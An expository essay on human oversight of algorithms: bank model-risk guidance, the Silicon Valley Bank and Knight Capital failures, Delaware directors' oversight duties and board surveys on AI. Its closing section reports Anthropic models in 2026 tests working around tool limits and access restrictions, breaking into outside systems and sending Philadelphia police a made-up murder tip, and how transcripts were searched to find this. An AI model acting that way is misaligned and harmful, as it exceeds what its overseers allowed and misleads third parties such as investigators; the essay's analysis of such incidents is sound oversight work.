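Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), arguing that rules requiring oversight are worse than ineffective. People cannot reliably correct an algorithm, so the rules do not prevent harm, but they make officials feel safe adopting systems they might otherwise have rejected. An agency can then answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the employee who reviews its output. The Ombudsman's 2017 report similarly helped shield Robodebt from criticism.

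The Act's defenders have several replies. The Act requires more than a person's presence, since the overseer must have training and authority, and the deployer must stop using a system that poses a serious enough risk. The Act also does not rely on oversight alone, because Article 14 refers in particular to risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include standards of accuracy. The Allegheny screeners show that people can limit the damage from a faulty system in the right conditions, so Green's premise is too strong as a general claim. People with AI also usually do better than people alone, so adding software to officials' work may improve an agency's decisions even if the officials are poor at checking the software.

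These replies succeed only if deployers create such conditions, and a regulator may have trouble checking whether they have. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) acknowledges that there are no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer sufficiently understands a system's limits. Without them, a deployer could present a training certificate and a job description, which show that an overseer has authority on paper but not that errors are corrected. In that case, Green's criticism would be largely right.

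A regulator could instead ask deployers to measure how well their overseers catch errors. The deployer would take old cases whose correct answers it knows, attach wrong scores to some of them, and give them to its overseers. Using closed cases avoids risk to the public, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to show screeners false scores in live cases. If an overseer corrected 60 of 100 wrong scores, her true rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. The deployer would also have to report how many right scores she rejected, because somebody who overruled every score would catch every error. People who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so the deployer would learn more by mixing the old cases into ordinary work, provided it removed them before anyone acted on the results.

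## How banks are told to check and challenge their models

Bank regulators in the United States advise banks to compare their models' outputs with known results, much as a deployer might test its overseers on old cases whose answers it already knows. Banks use these models to choose borrowers, value investments and estimate how much they could lose.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. In 2011 the two agencies expanded their earlier advice on testing models into guidance on how banks should build, use, check and oversee models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced it with a shorter version, SR 26-2. Both versions are guidance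 rather than law and deal with "model risk", the harm that follows when a model is wrong or when people use a sound model for the wrong purpose.

### Outcomes analysis and effective challenge

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what then happened. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made it one of three parts of checking a model, along with reviewing the model's design and monitoring it while the bank uses it. Under the guidance, the bank should decide beforehand how much error it will accept, and adjust or rebuild a model whose results keep falling outside that range. It should also track cases where staff overrule the model. If their decisions consistently turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

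Effective challenge is criticism of a model by people with the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to force a change. The 2011 version called these competence, incentives and influence. Reviewers should have no stake in a model's approval, and the agencies suggested tying their pay to the quality of their reviews. They should also have explicit authority to challenge the developers and take their findings to more senior people. The agencies wrote that a bank could demonstrate reviewers' influence by pointing to models it had changed because of their reviews.

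The agencies did not want banks to rely on a model's users to check and challenge it. A business manager is likely to complain about a model that hurts her results but not about one that makes them look better, and she may think a model is safe merely because its decisions look profitable.

### A back-test of 10,000 loans

A back-test is an outcomes analysis for a period whose data the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. The bank expects 200 defaults, but 290 occur. If each loan has a 2 per cent chance of default and the defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

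√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14 defaults

so 290 is 90 ÷ 14 = 6.4 standard deviations too high. The bank would have between 173 and 227 defaults in about 95 per cent of years, and chance alone would produce 290 or more about once in a billion years.

But defaults are not independent, because a recession or the closure of a large employer affects many borrowers at once. Let ρ be the correlation between the defaults of any two borrowers. For *n* loans that each have a chance *p* of default,

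standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

Suppose that one year in four is a recession, and that 2.9 per cent of borrowers default in a recession and 1.7 per cent in other years, so the average is still 2 per cent. The correlation between any two loans' defaults is only about 0.0014, but it applies to nearly 50 million pairs of loans and raises the standard deviation of the number of defaults from 14 to 54. The 290 defaults are then only 1.7 standard deviations above the expected number. The bank should expect at least that many about one year in eight, even if its model is right on average. To strengthen the test, the bank needs results from more years, because adding loans that go through the same year would hardly help.

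A recession excuses a model's error only if the bank built the model to predict the average over good and bad years. If the bank uses the model to forecast the coming year, a forecast that missed because of a recession still counts as wrong.

Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should investigate whether the model left out something important, combined its inputs wrongly, or was wrong only by chance. It could begin by comparing default rates across groups of borrowers. Suppose 2,000 of the borrowers applied through a new website, and 126 of them defaulted (6.3 per cent), compared with 164 of the other 8,000 (just over 2 per cent). A recession would probably have raised both rates, so it is more likely that website applicants differ in a way the model does not measure. Raising every prediction from 2 to 2.9 per cent would make the total right, but the model would then overestimate the risk for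 most borrowers and still greatly underestimate it for website applicants.

The bank should therefore restrict the model's use for website applicants while it rebuilds that part, and have someone independent review the change. Before switching, it should test both the old and new versions against later results, a step the agencies called parallel outcomes analysis. If the extra defaults were instead spread evenly, and credit bureau data showed that other lenders had also seen more defaults, the bank could reasonably keep the model and set aside more money for losses.

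This test covers only loans the bank made, and the guidance gives banks little reason to find out how many good borrowers the model refused. In the 2026 version, model risk means "adverse financial consequences", and a refused applicant's loss is not a cost to the bank.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

The agencies kept outcomes analysis and effective challenge but gave banks more freedom in how to apply them. The table compares the 2011 version with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

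| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods, and no generative or agentic AI |
| Board | Sets the framework, receives regular reports and orders changes where needed | No detailed duties |
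| Periodic review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model |
| Back-testing | Detailed advice on methods and on what to do with the results | A brief mention as one possible method |
| Banks that depart from the guidance | All banks should make their policies consistent with it | Supervisors will not criticise them for it |

(The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion, but the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the original cover letter, addressed all the banks it supervised.)

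The agencies cite fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. They want each bank to match its effort to the risk its models pose. Orrick reports that the 2011 version had come to work more like fixed rules than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already had to clarify that community banks need not validate their models every year. This is a fair reason for a lighter approach at small banks, since a bank that buys a single credit model gains little from procedures designed for a bank with hundreds.

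It is a weaker reason for dropping the board's duties at the largest banks. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a consultancy's summary, suggests that banks with serious model risk may keep their boards involved while others cut back. But the managers who would judge that risk are often the ones whose models the board would question.

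The new version says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices. If an examiner finds that a bank has never back-tested an important model, she therefore has to argue that the omission is unsafe, not just that it departs from the guidance. The agencies can reply that guidance was never binding.

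The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers ordinary machine-learning models, including those that score borrowers. For systems it doesn't cover, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems themselves, particularly with AI agents. The exclusion has some logic, since a chatbot's reply, unlike a default forecast, may have more than one correct answer, but that is a reason to write different guidance rather than none. The agencies said in April 2026 that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

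### Silicon Valley Bank: changing the model after it showed a breach

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology companies and their investors. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and it failed on 10 March 2023. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review that year blames the bank's board and managers first, but also the Federal Reserve's own supervisors.

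The bank measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. One model forecast how rate changes would affect its interest income, generally over the next year. Another estimated how they would affect its "economic value of equity", the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. The second measure covers a longer period, and the bank had intermittently breached its limits on that measure since 2017.

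The result depends heavily on how long customers will leave their money in the bank. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and deposits of $90 billion, so its equity is worth $10 billion. For each year of an asset's duration (roughly, the average time until it pays out), the asset loses about 1 per cent of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits have the opposite effect, because the bank gains by holding cheap money while rates are high, and it gains more the longer the money stays. So

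fall in equity ≈ 1% × (asset duration × $100 billion − deposit duration × $90 billion)

If the assets have a duration of five years and the deposits four, the bank would lose $1.4 billion, or 14 per cent of its equity. If it assumes five years for the deposits and keeps the same assets, the loss is $0.5 billion, or 5 per cent. If its customers would actually leave after a year, the loss is $4.1 billion, or 41 per cent.

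Managers at Silicon Valley Bank made this kind of change in April 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, they responded to the breaches by assuming that deposits would last longer. The reported risk fell, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet". They had a consultant's study of deposits to support the change, but the Federal Reserve considered the assumption unsubstantiated because the bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown very recently, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money.

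According to an FDIC court filing from January 2025, quoted in bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, SVB's outer limit was a 10 per cent loss for a one-point change in rates. The FDIC alleges that officers, at the chief financial officer's insistence, raised the assumed time that deposits would stay at the bank from 5.5 years to 12, and that nobody on the two committees responsible objected. In October 2025 a judge allowed the FDIC's lawsuit against the former executives and directors to proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025)). Under a later ruling, the court can judge the officers by the ordinary standard of negligence, while California law gives directors more protection (Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026)).

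The change helped only temporarily. Between March and July 2022 the bank also removed its hedges against rising rates, because it was more worried about losing income if rates fell. Rates kept rising, customers withdrew money or moved it to accounts that paid interest, and the bank was soon over its limits again. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. They had good reason to hurry, because 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 per cent at other large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

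The 2011 guidance applied throughout, and the bank fell short of nearly all of it. It did no back-testing of its interest-rate models. Its risk managers worked with the business instead of challenging it. Its internal auditors had found wrong data and weak controls by December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did.

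Outcomes analysis would have warned the managers. The longer deposit assumption already conflicted with the bank's own experience when they first discussed it with supervisors in January 2022. The income model also predicted that income would rise with interest rates, but income fell. The managers had known of the breaches for years, though, so they might have explained away a warning from a better model too. A reviewer with the power to reject the new assumption would probably have made more difference. A simpler safeguard would have been to keep reporting the result under the old assumption next to the new one, much as parallel outcomes analysis requires. In the example above, the board would have seen both 14 and 5 per cent, and could have asked what had changed.

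Supervisors also saw the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and noted the lack of back-testing in 2020 and 2021. They passed on their concerns as advice or spoken remarks, or not at all, and issued no formal finding on the models until November 2022. A single examiner covered interest-rate risk, sometimes along with other subjects, in two or three weeks. The bank's satisfactory rating gave supervisors a reason not to look harder, and they postponed a full examination of this risk to the third quarter of 2023.

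The Federal Reserve partly blames a change in its own culture. From 2018 it stressed publicly that guidance does not have the force of law, and supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve concedes that the effect on this bank is difficult to judge. Still, its review is the best evidence for critics of the 2026 version, because the new sentence on supervisory criticism puts similar pressure on examiners.

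Not everyone concluded that supervisors should be tougher. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had come to resemble management consultants and should direct their existing powers at the core financial risks. The bank's 31 open findings partly support this view. About a dozen concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one the interest-rate models. But six concerned liquidity, which was central to the failure, and the bank had not resolved those either.

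### Knight Capital: 97 emails and 45 minutes

Silicon Valley Bank's managers had years to respond, whereas Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had an hour and a half before the market opened on 1 August 2012. Knight then lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account of Knight's losses comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

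Knight was updating the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing Power Peg again, so the eighth server kept trading after orders were complete. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

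Starting at about 8.01 that morning, before trading opened at 9.30, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 emails that named the trading software and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that the emails gave Knight a chance to find and fix the fault in time. That chance may be easier to see in hindsight, because the message would have been cryptic to anyone who didn't know what Power Peg was. But Knight could have made the emails far more useful by deciding beforehand who should read them and what that person should do.

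Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no rule on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

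In earlier reviews, Knight's staff listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if the trading software itself failed. After a trading desk used test data by mistake in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed only that problem. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

The banking guidance did not apply to Knight, and it would have helped little. A back-test compares forecasts with results over months or years, while Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. Knight needed a computer to compare the orders entering the software with the orders leaving it, and a limit that stopped trading automatically. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the time staff stopped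 the software, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

An AI agent that can place orders or move money is more like Knight's software than a credit model, because it can do great damage before anyone reads a report. The 2026 guidance does not cover these agents, so each bank has to decide for itself which limits should stop them automatically.

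## What company directors must know, and what they are told about AI

In April 2026 US bank regulators dropped their detailed advice on what boards should do about models, but company law still requires directors of banks and other companies to keep themselves informed. The best-known version of this duty comes from Delaware, the main state where US companies incorporate. Directors of Delaware companies can be personally liable if they knowingly fail to get information about serious risks to the company or knowingly ignore the information they have.

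The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or by consciously disregarding a clear warning from such a system, which judges call a "red flag". In both cases they must have acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and directors who honestly tried to set up a good system are not liable just because it failed.

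Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and the company receives any damages. Normally the board decides whether the company should sue. Shareholders can go ahead without the board only if they show, with specific facts, that too many directors could not decide impartially, for example because they might be liable themselves. They must do this before the court lets them question witnesses, so they rely heavily on internal records, which Delaware law allows them to request.

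### Ice cream and aircraft

In 2015 products from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its staff. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) described what the directors had heard beforehand, taking the shareholder's allegations as true, as courts must at this stage of a case. Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about them, but the board's minutes never mentioned them. The only reference to food safety before the first recall was a manager's report to the board in September 2014 that an outside audit of sanitation had gone well.

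The Court of Chancery had dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had safety manuals, an outside laboratory and government inspections, so the judge thought the shareholder was only complaining that the system had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because these measures kept only managers informed. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject, and did not require managers to report on it. Strine wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream, and that directors had to make a good-faith effort to receive reports about it.

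The next major case centred on software. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS had pushed their noses down after false readings from a single, unreliable sensor. Boeing had found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed pilots would respond within four.

Shareholders obtained more than 44,000 internal Boeing documents. In *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) found much the same gaps as at Blue Bell. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and Boeing's lawyer knew of nothing in the record suggesting that the board had heard about MCAS before the first crash. After the crash, the chief executive wrote to the directors at his own discretion, told them the aircraft was safe, and blamed the airline's crew and repair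 shops. The directors did not press him, and in February 2019 they decided to delay their own investigation. Zurn treated the first crash as a red flag and let the shareholders pursue both kinds of claim. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and reforms that included a board committee on safety.

### A board that received plenty of reports

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, but this time the court dismissed the case. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Directors had received figures on defective parts, repairs, debris left in aircraft and faulty records, along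 with managers' plans to reduce them.

The shareholders tried to use these reports as evidence that the directors had known of the danger. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, quote the court's objection that this would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) lists four conditions that a report must meet to count as a red flag:

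1. It reaches the directors.
2. It points to illegality or imminent serious harm to the company so clearly that they obviously need to act.
3. They consciously ignore it.
4. It is closely connected to the harm that follows.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Boeing's own lawyers, Nelles, Traps and colleagues, add that general reports of operating risks, with plans to address them, may show that oversight is working. That fairly describes what the directors tried to do, but the reports did not prevent the accident, and the workers who took out the bolts had not recorded doing so. A court deciding a Caremark claim asks whether directors honestly tried to stay informed and to respond, so a board can meet its legal duty even if its oversight system misses a critical fault.

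### Officers and the flow of bad news

At both Blue Bell and Boeing, managers had bad news that did not reach the board. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. It did so partly because boards depend on officers for information. According to the law firm Duane Morris, shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, had ignored sexual harassment across the company and taken part in it. Officers are responsible only for their own areas and, like directors, are liable only for bad faith.

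Under this ruling, a lender's head of technology who learns that a credit model is illegally rejecting large numbers of good applicants would have to deal with the problem or report it to someone who can. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker than the ruling suggests, though. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the whole suit five weeks later, finding that there was no adequate claim against the directors and that the shareholders had not shown the board was unfit to decide whether to sue. In practice, an officer who hides bad news from the board faces the greatest risk from the board itself.

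Few claims survive a motion to dismiss. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes one that did, in September 2025. According to a blog at Columbia Law School, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers reached trial in July 2025, perhaps the first against a director of a public company to do so. Blue Bell's directors went on trial in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written a week after the trial ended, predicted that they would probably win, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

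### What a warning on record can do

These decisions give directors a strong reason to ask for reports and keep them. In the 2021 Boeing case, the court was willing to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if the company's documents contained none. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) therefore told boards to document their safety oversight in records they could show to shareholders.

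But a record can also prove what directors knew. On 15 March 2019, days after the second 737 MAX crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed by email that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. Zurn cited this sensible suggestion as evidence that the directors knew they should have had a system for receiving safety information. The law firm Akerman similarly describes records that can "either shield or expose" a company when investors sue for fraud.

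How the two incentives balance depends on the risk:

| | The board receives no reports | It receives reports and responds | It ignores a clear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk central to the business | Possible liability | Strong protection | Possible liability |
| Lesser risk | Little danger of liability | Strong protection | Possible liability |

A lender's directors would be unwise to avoid reports on the model it uses to choose borrowers. But at a furniture maker that uses software to screen job applicants, a director who cared only about her own liability, and doubted that managers would fix a biased tool, would be safer not asking about it.

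The 2026 Boeing decision should reassure directors who fear that every report will be used against them, but it protects them only from claims by their own shareholders. A rejected applicant could still use a damaging report in a discrimination case against the company, which is one reason New York employers might pay for a bias audit and then not publish it. Directors who want to protect the company may therefore prefer not to commission the report, even if they face little personal risk.

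### Experiments on deliberate ignorance

People also avoid unwelcome information when no court is involved. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked players to choose between two payments. Option A gave the player $6 and a stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Fourteen of the 19 players (74 per cent) chose B.

In a second version, the player still got $6 for A and $5 for B, but did not know what the stranger would get. The stranger was equally likely to get $1 for A and $5 for B, as before, or $5 for A and $1 for B, in which case A was better for both. The player could find out for free by clicking a button. Fourteen of 32 players (44 per cent) did not click. Among the 16 whose payments were the same as in the first version, only six (38 per cent) chose B. Many people were evidently willing to share when they knew the consequences, but took the extra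 dollar when they could avoid knowing.

With only 32 players, the true share who would not click could be anywhere from about 28 to 61 per cent. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) gives a firmer estimate, pooling experiments of this type with 6,531 participants. About 40 per cent avoided free information about how their choice affected others. Participants were about 16 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

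These games support the claim that directors may be tempted not to ask, but they can't show how many directors avoid asking. The players made anonymous choices over a few dollars and faced no penalty for ignorance. Directors decide in groups, with minutes and lawyers, and can be liable for not knowing about a central risk, which should make avoidance rarer. But a director who asks may have to halt a profitable product, which is a much stronger reason not to ask than one dollar.

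Directors also depend on managers for information, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a board avoided bad news or trusted someone who hid it. Testimony from the Blue Bell trial suggests a clearer case of avoidance, though by a manager rather than the board. *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (Kay, 2026) reports a senior manager's account that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products.

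### How the duty might apply to AI

By mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI oversight (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026), but law firms have written a good deal about the possibility. In an example from Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), employees use an AI tool to draft a chief executive's answers to investors. Nobody checks the answers properly, and one misdescribes the company's compliance with disclosure rules. The mistake could be expensive, but a single unchecked answer would hardly show that the directors had acted in bad faith. A lender's shareholders would have a better case if its board had never asked for any report on whether its credit model broke discrimination law.

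A harder problem arises when AI is part of the reporting system. Matera (2026) points out in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance, detect unusual activity and watch for cyberattacks. Suppose software screens 10,000 customer complaints, sends 500 to the compliance team and misses 400 that are just as serious. The board gets a regular report on the 500 and has no reason to suspect that the other 400 exist. A Caremark claim would probably fail, because the directors had a reporting system and did not ignore it. They could discover the problem with little work by having staff read a random 200 of the 9,500 complaints the software passed over, since about eight of the 200 would be serious.

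### What surveys show about boards

Surveys suggest that boards discuss AI more than they used to, but most do not discuss it at every meeting. In a Deloitte survey described in *Governance of AI*, by Marks, Abrash and Probst, 31 per cent of directors and executives said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45 per cent in the previous survey. Only 17 per cent said the board discussed it at every meeting, compared with 26 per cent in Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026). In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62 per cent of directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, but that could mean only once a year.

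None of the public summaries gives the number of respondents, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error or tell whether the rise from 17 to 26 per cent reflects a real change or different samples. Deloitte and Protiviti sell advice on managing AI, and NACD, an association of company directors, sells memberships, so all three benefit if directors feel they are falling behind. Protiviti recommends that boards consider discussing AI at every meeting, and reports that 63 per cent of boards do so at companies with high returns from AI, compared with 13 per cent at those with low returns. But the high returns may be the reason for the discussions, because companies that earn a lot from AI have more to discuss.

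The time a board spends discussing AI is also a poor measure of what its directors learn. In the Deloitte survey, 66 per cent of respondents said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. Boards were more likely to discuss it with the head of information or technology (72 per cent) than with the chief risk officer (12 per cent). The executive who chose a system has a reason to present it favourably, much as a business manager may overlook the faults of a model that improves her results.

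The summaries do not report how many boards receive any AI metrics, let alone figures on errors, complaints or reversed decisions. Deloitte's suggested questions for directors cover the company's list of AI uses, training, strategic goals and handling of bias, but not how often staff reverse the software's decisions. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) comes closer, advising boards to expect reports on serious incidents and on risk as well as business value, but this is also a consultancy's advice and does not show what boards actually receive.

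### Counting projects and counting mistakes

An insurer that uses software to decide 40,000 claims a year might tell its board that it has 14 AI projects and 3,000 software licences, has trained 90 per cent of its staff, and has saved $4 million. All of this could be true while the software rejects valid claims, and directors need information about the outcomes of claims to find out whether it does.

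Suppose the software decided 40,000 claims and refused 4,000 of them, 400 customers appealed, and staff reversed 240 of those refusals. A manager could accurately report that staff reversed 0.6 per cent of all decisions, or 60 per cent of the refusals that customers appealed. The board should see both figures, because the first sounds excellent and the second alarming.

Neither figure covers the 3,600 customers who were refused and did not appeal. If experienced staff re-examined a random 200 of these customers' cases and found 30 mistakes, the insurer could estimate that it had wrongly refused about 540 of the 3,600, more than twice the number who won appeals. The true number would probably be between 360 and 720.

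The same sample could give a first indication of unequal treatment. Suppose half of the 200 customers had filed their claims in English and half in Spanish, and the staff found 10 mistakes in the English claims and 20 in the Spanish ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 20, so the board should ask for a larger sample before drawing a conclusion.

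Directors who received these figures and ordered a correction would be well protected against a Caremark claim. Those who saw only the list of projects might also be safe, unless the refusals broke the law or seriously damaged the insurer. The mistakes harm the customers who were wrongly refused, but the duty of oversight protects the company and its shareholders.

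## How Anthropic and OpenAI acted on what they learned about their own models

Developers of AI agents can save a transcript of every test, including the instructions the agent received, the pages it opened and the messages it sent. This gives them better records than an insurer, which has to re-examine refused claims to learn how often its software was wrong. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, found in such transcripts that its models had acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. One of these cases went unnoticed for ten weeks. That September its competitor OpenAI shelved a new model because it had done badly in tests.

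### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data without the required payment or permission, and avoided limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a model cannot finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

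In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but did not rule out filling in forms. The model therefore did not have to work around any restriction when, late on 18 July, it opened a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and sent a tip. Writing as a witness, it claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields blank.

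Anthropic was investigating other incidents at the time:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the tip |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and stops those tests the same day |
| 30 July | It discloses three break-ins by its models into other organisations' systems |
| 9 September | It discloses a fourth |
| 28 September | It discovers the tip |
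| 7 October | It tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Company representatives meet the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police issue a statement |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic messaged them 81 days after the tip, but for the first 72 days it did not know what had happened. The remaining nine days are harder to excuse because the police needed only a short message, though Anthropic had several agencies to notify.

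*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found their own copy in the website's records. The site's email system had marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators.

Anthropic says that this case and the others had "minimal real-world impact". It thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but adds that further analysis may change its view. In Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*, the police reply that their safeguards limited the impact but did not make the act less serious. The police have the better argument about how well Anthropic controlled its test. The harm was small because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not run and probably did not know about. Judging the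 test by that result would be the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. Anthropic's view of the model's intentions matters for how it trains the next model, but the tip would have misled a detective whether or not the model meant to deceive.

### Why nobody had read the transcript

The review that began on 23 July covered cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic dated the earliest incidents it found to April. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained the fourth break-in, which happened in January.

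Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person about 77 working years at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again, and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search is reliable. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. All four also came from tests by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet while its instructions described the environment as a simulation. A search that finds incidents like these may miss other kinds.

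The false tip came to light nineteen days after Anthropic published these results. The search may not have included the July transcript, and even if it did, its main purpose was to find break-ins, which filling in a public form is not. Anthropic had a complete record of the tip but apparently nobody whose job was to read it, whereas Knight Capital's unread warning emails at least had recipients.

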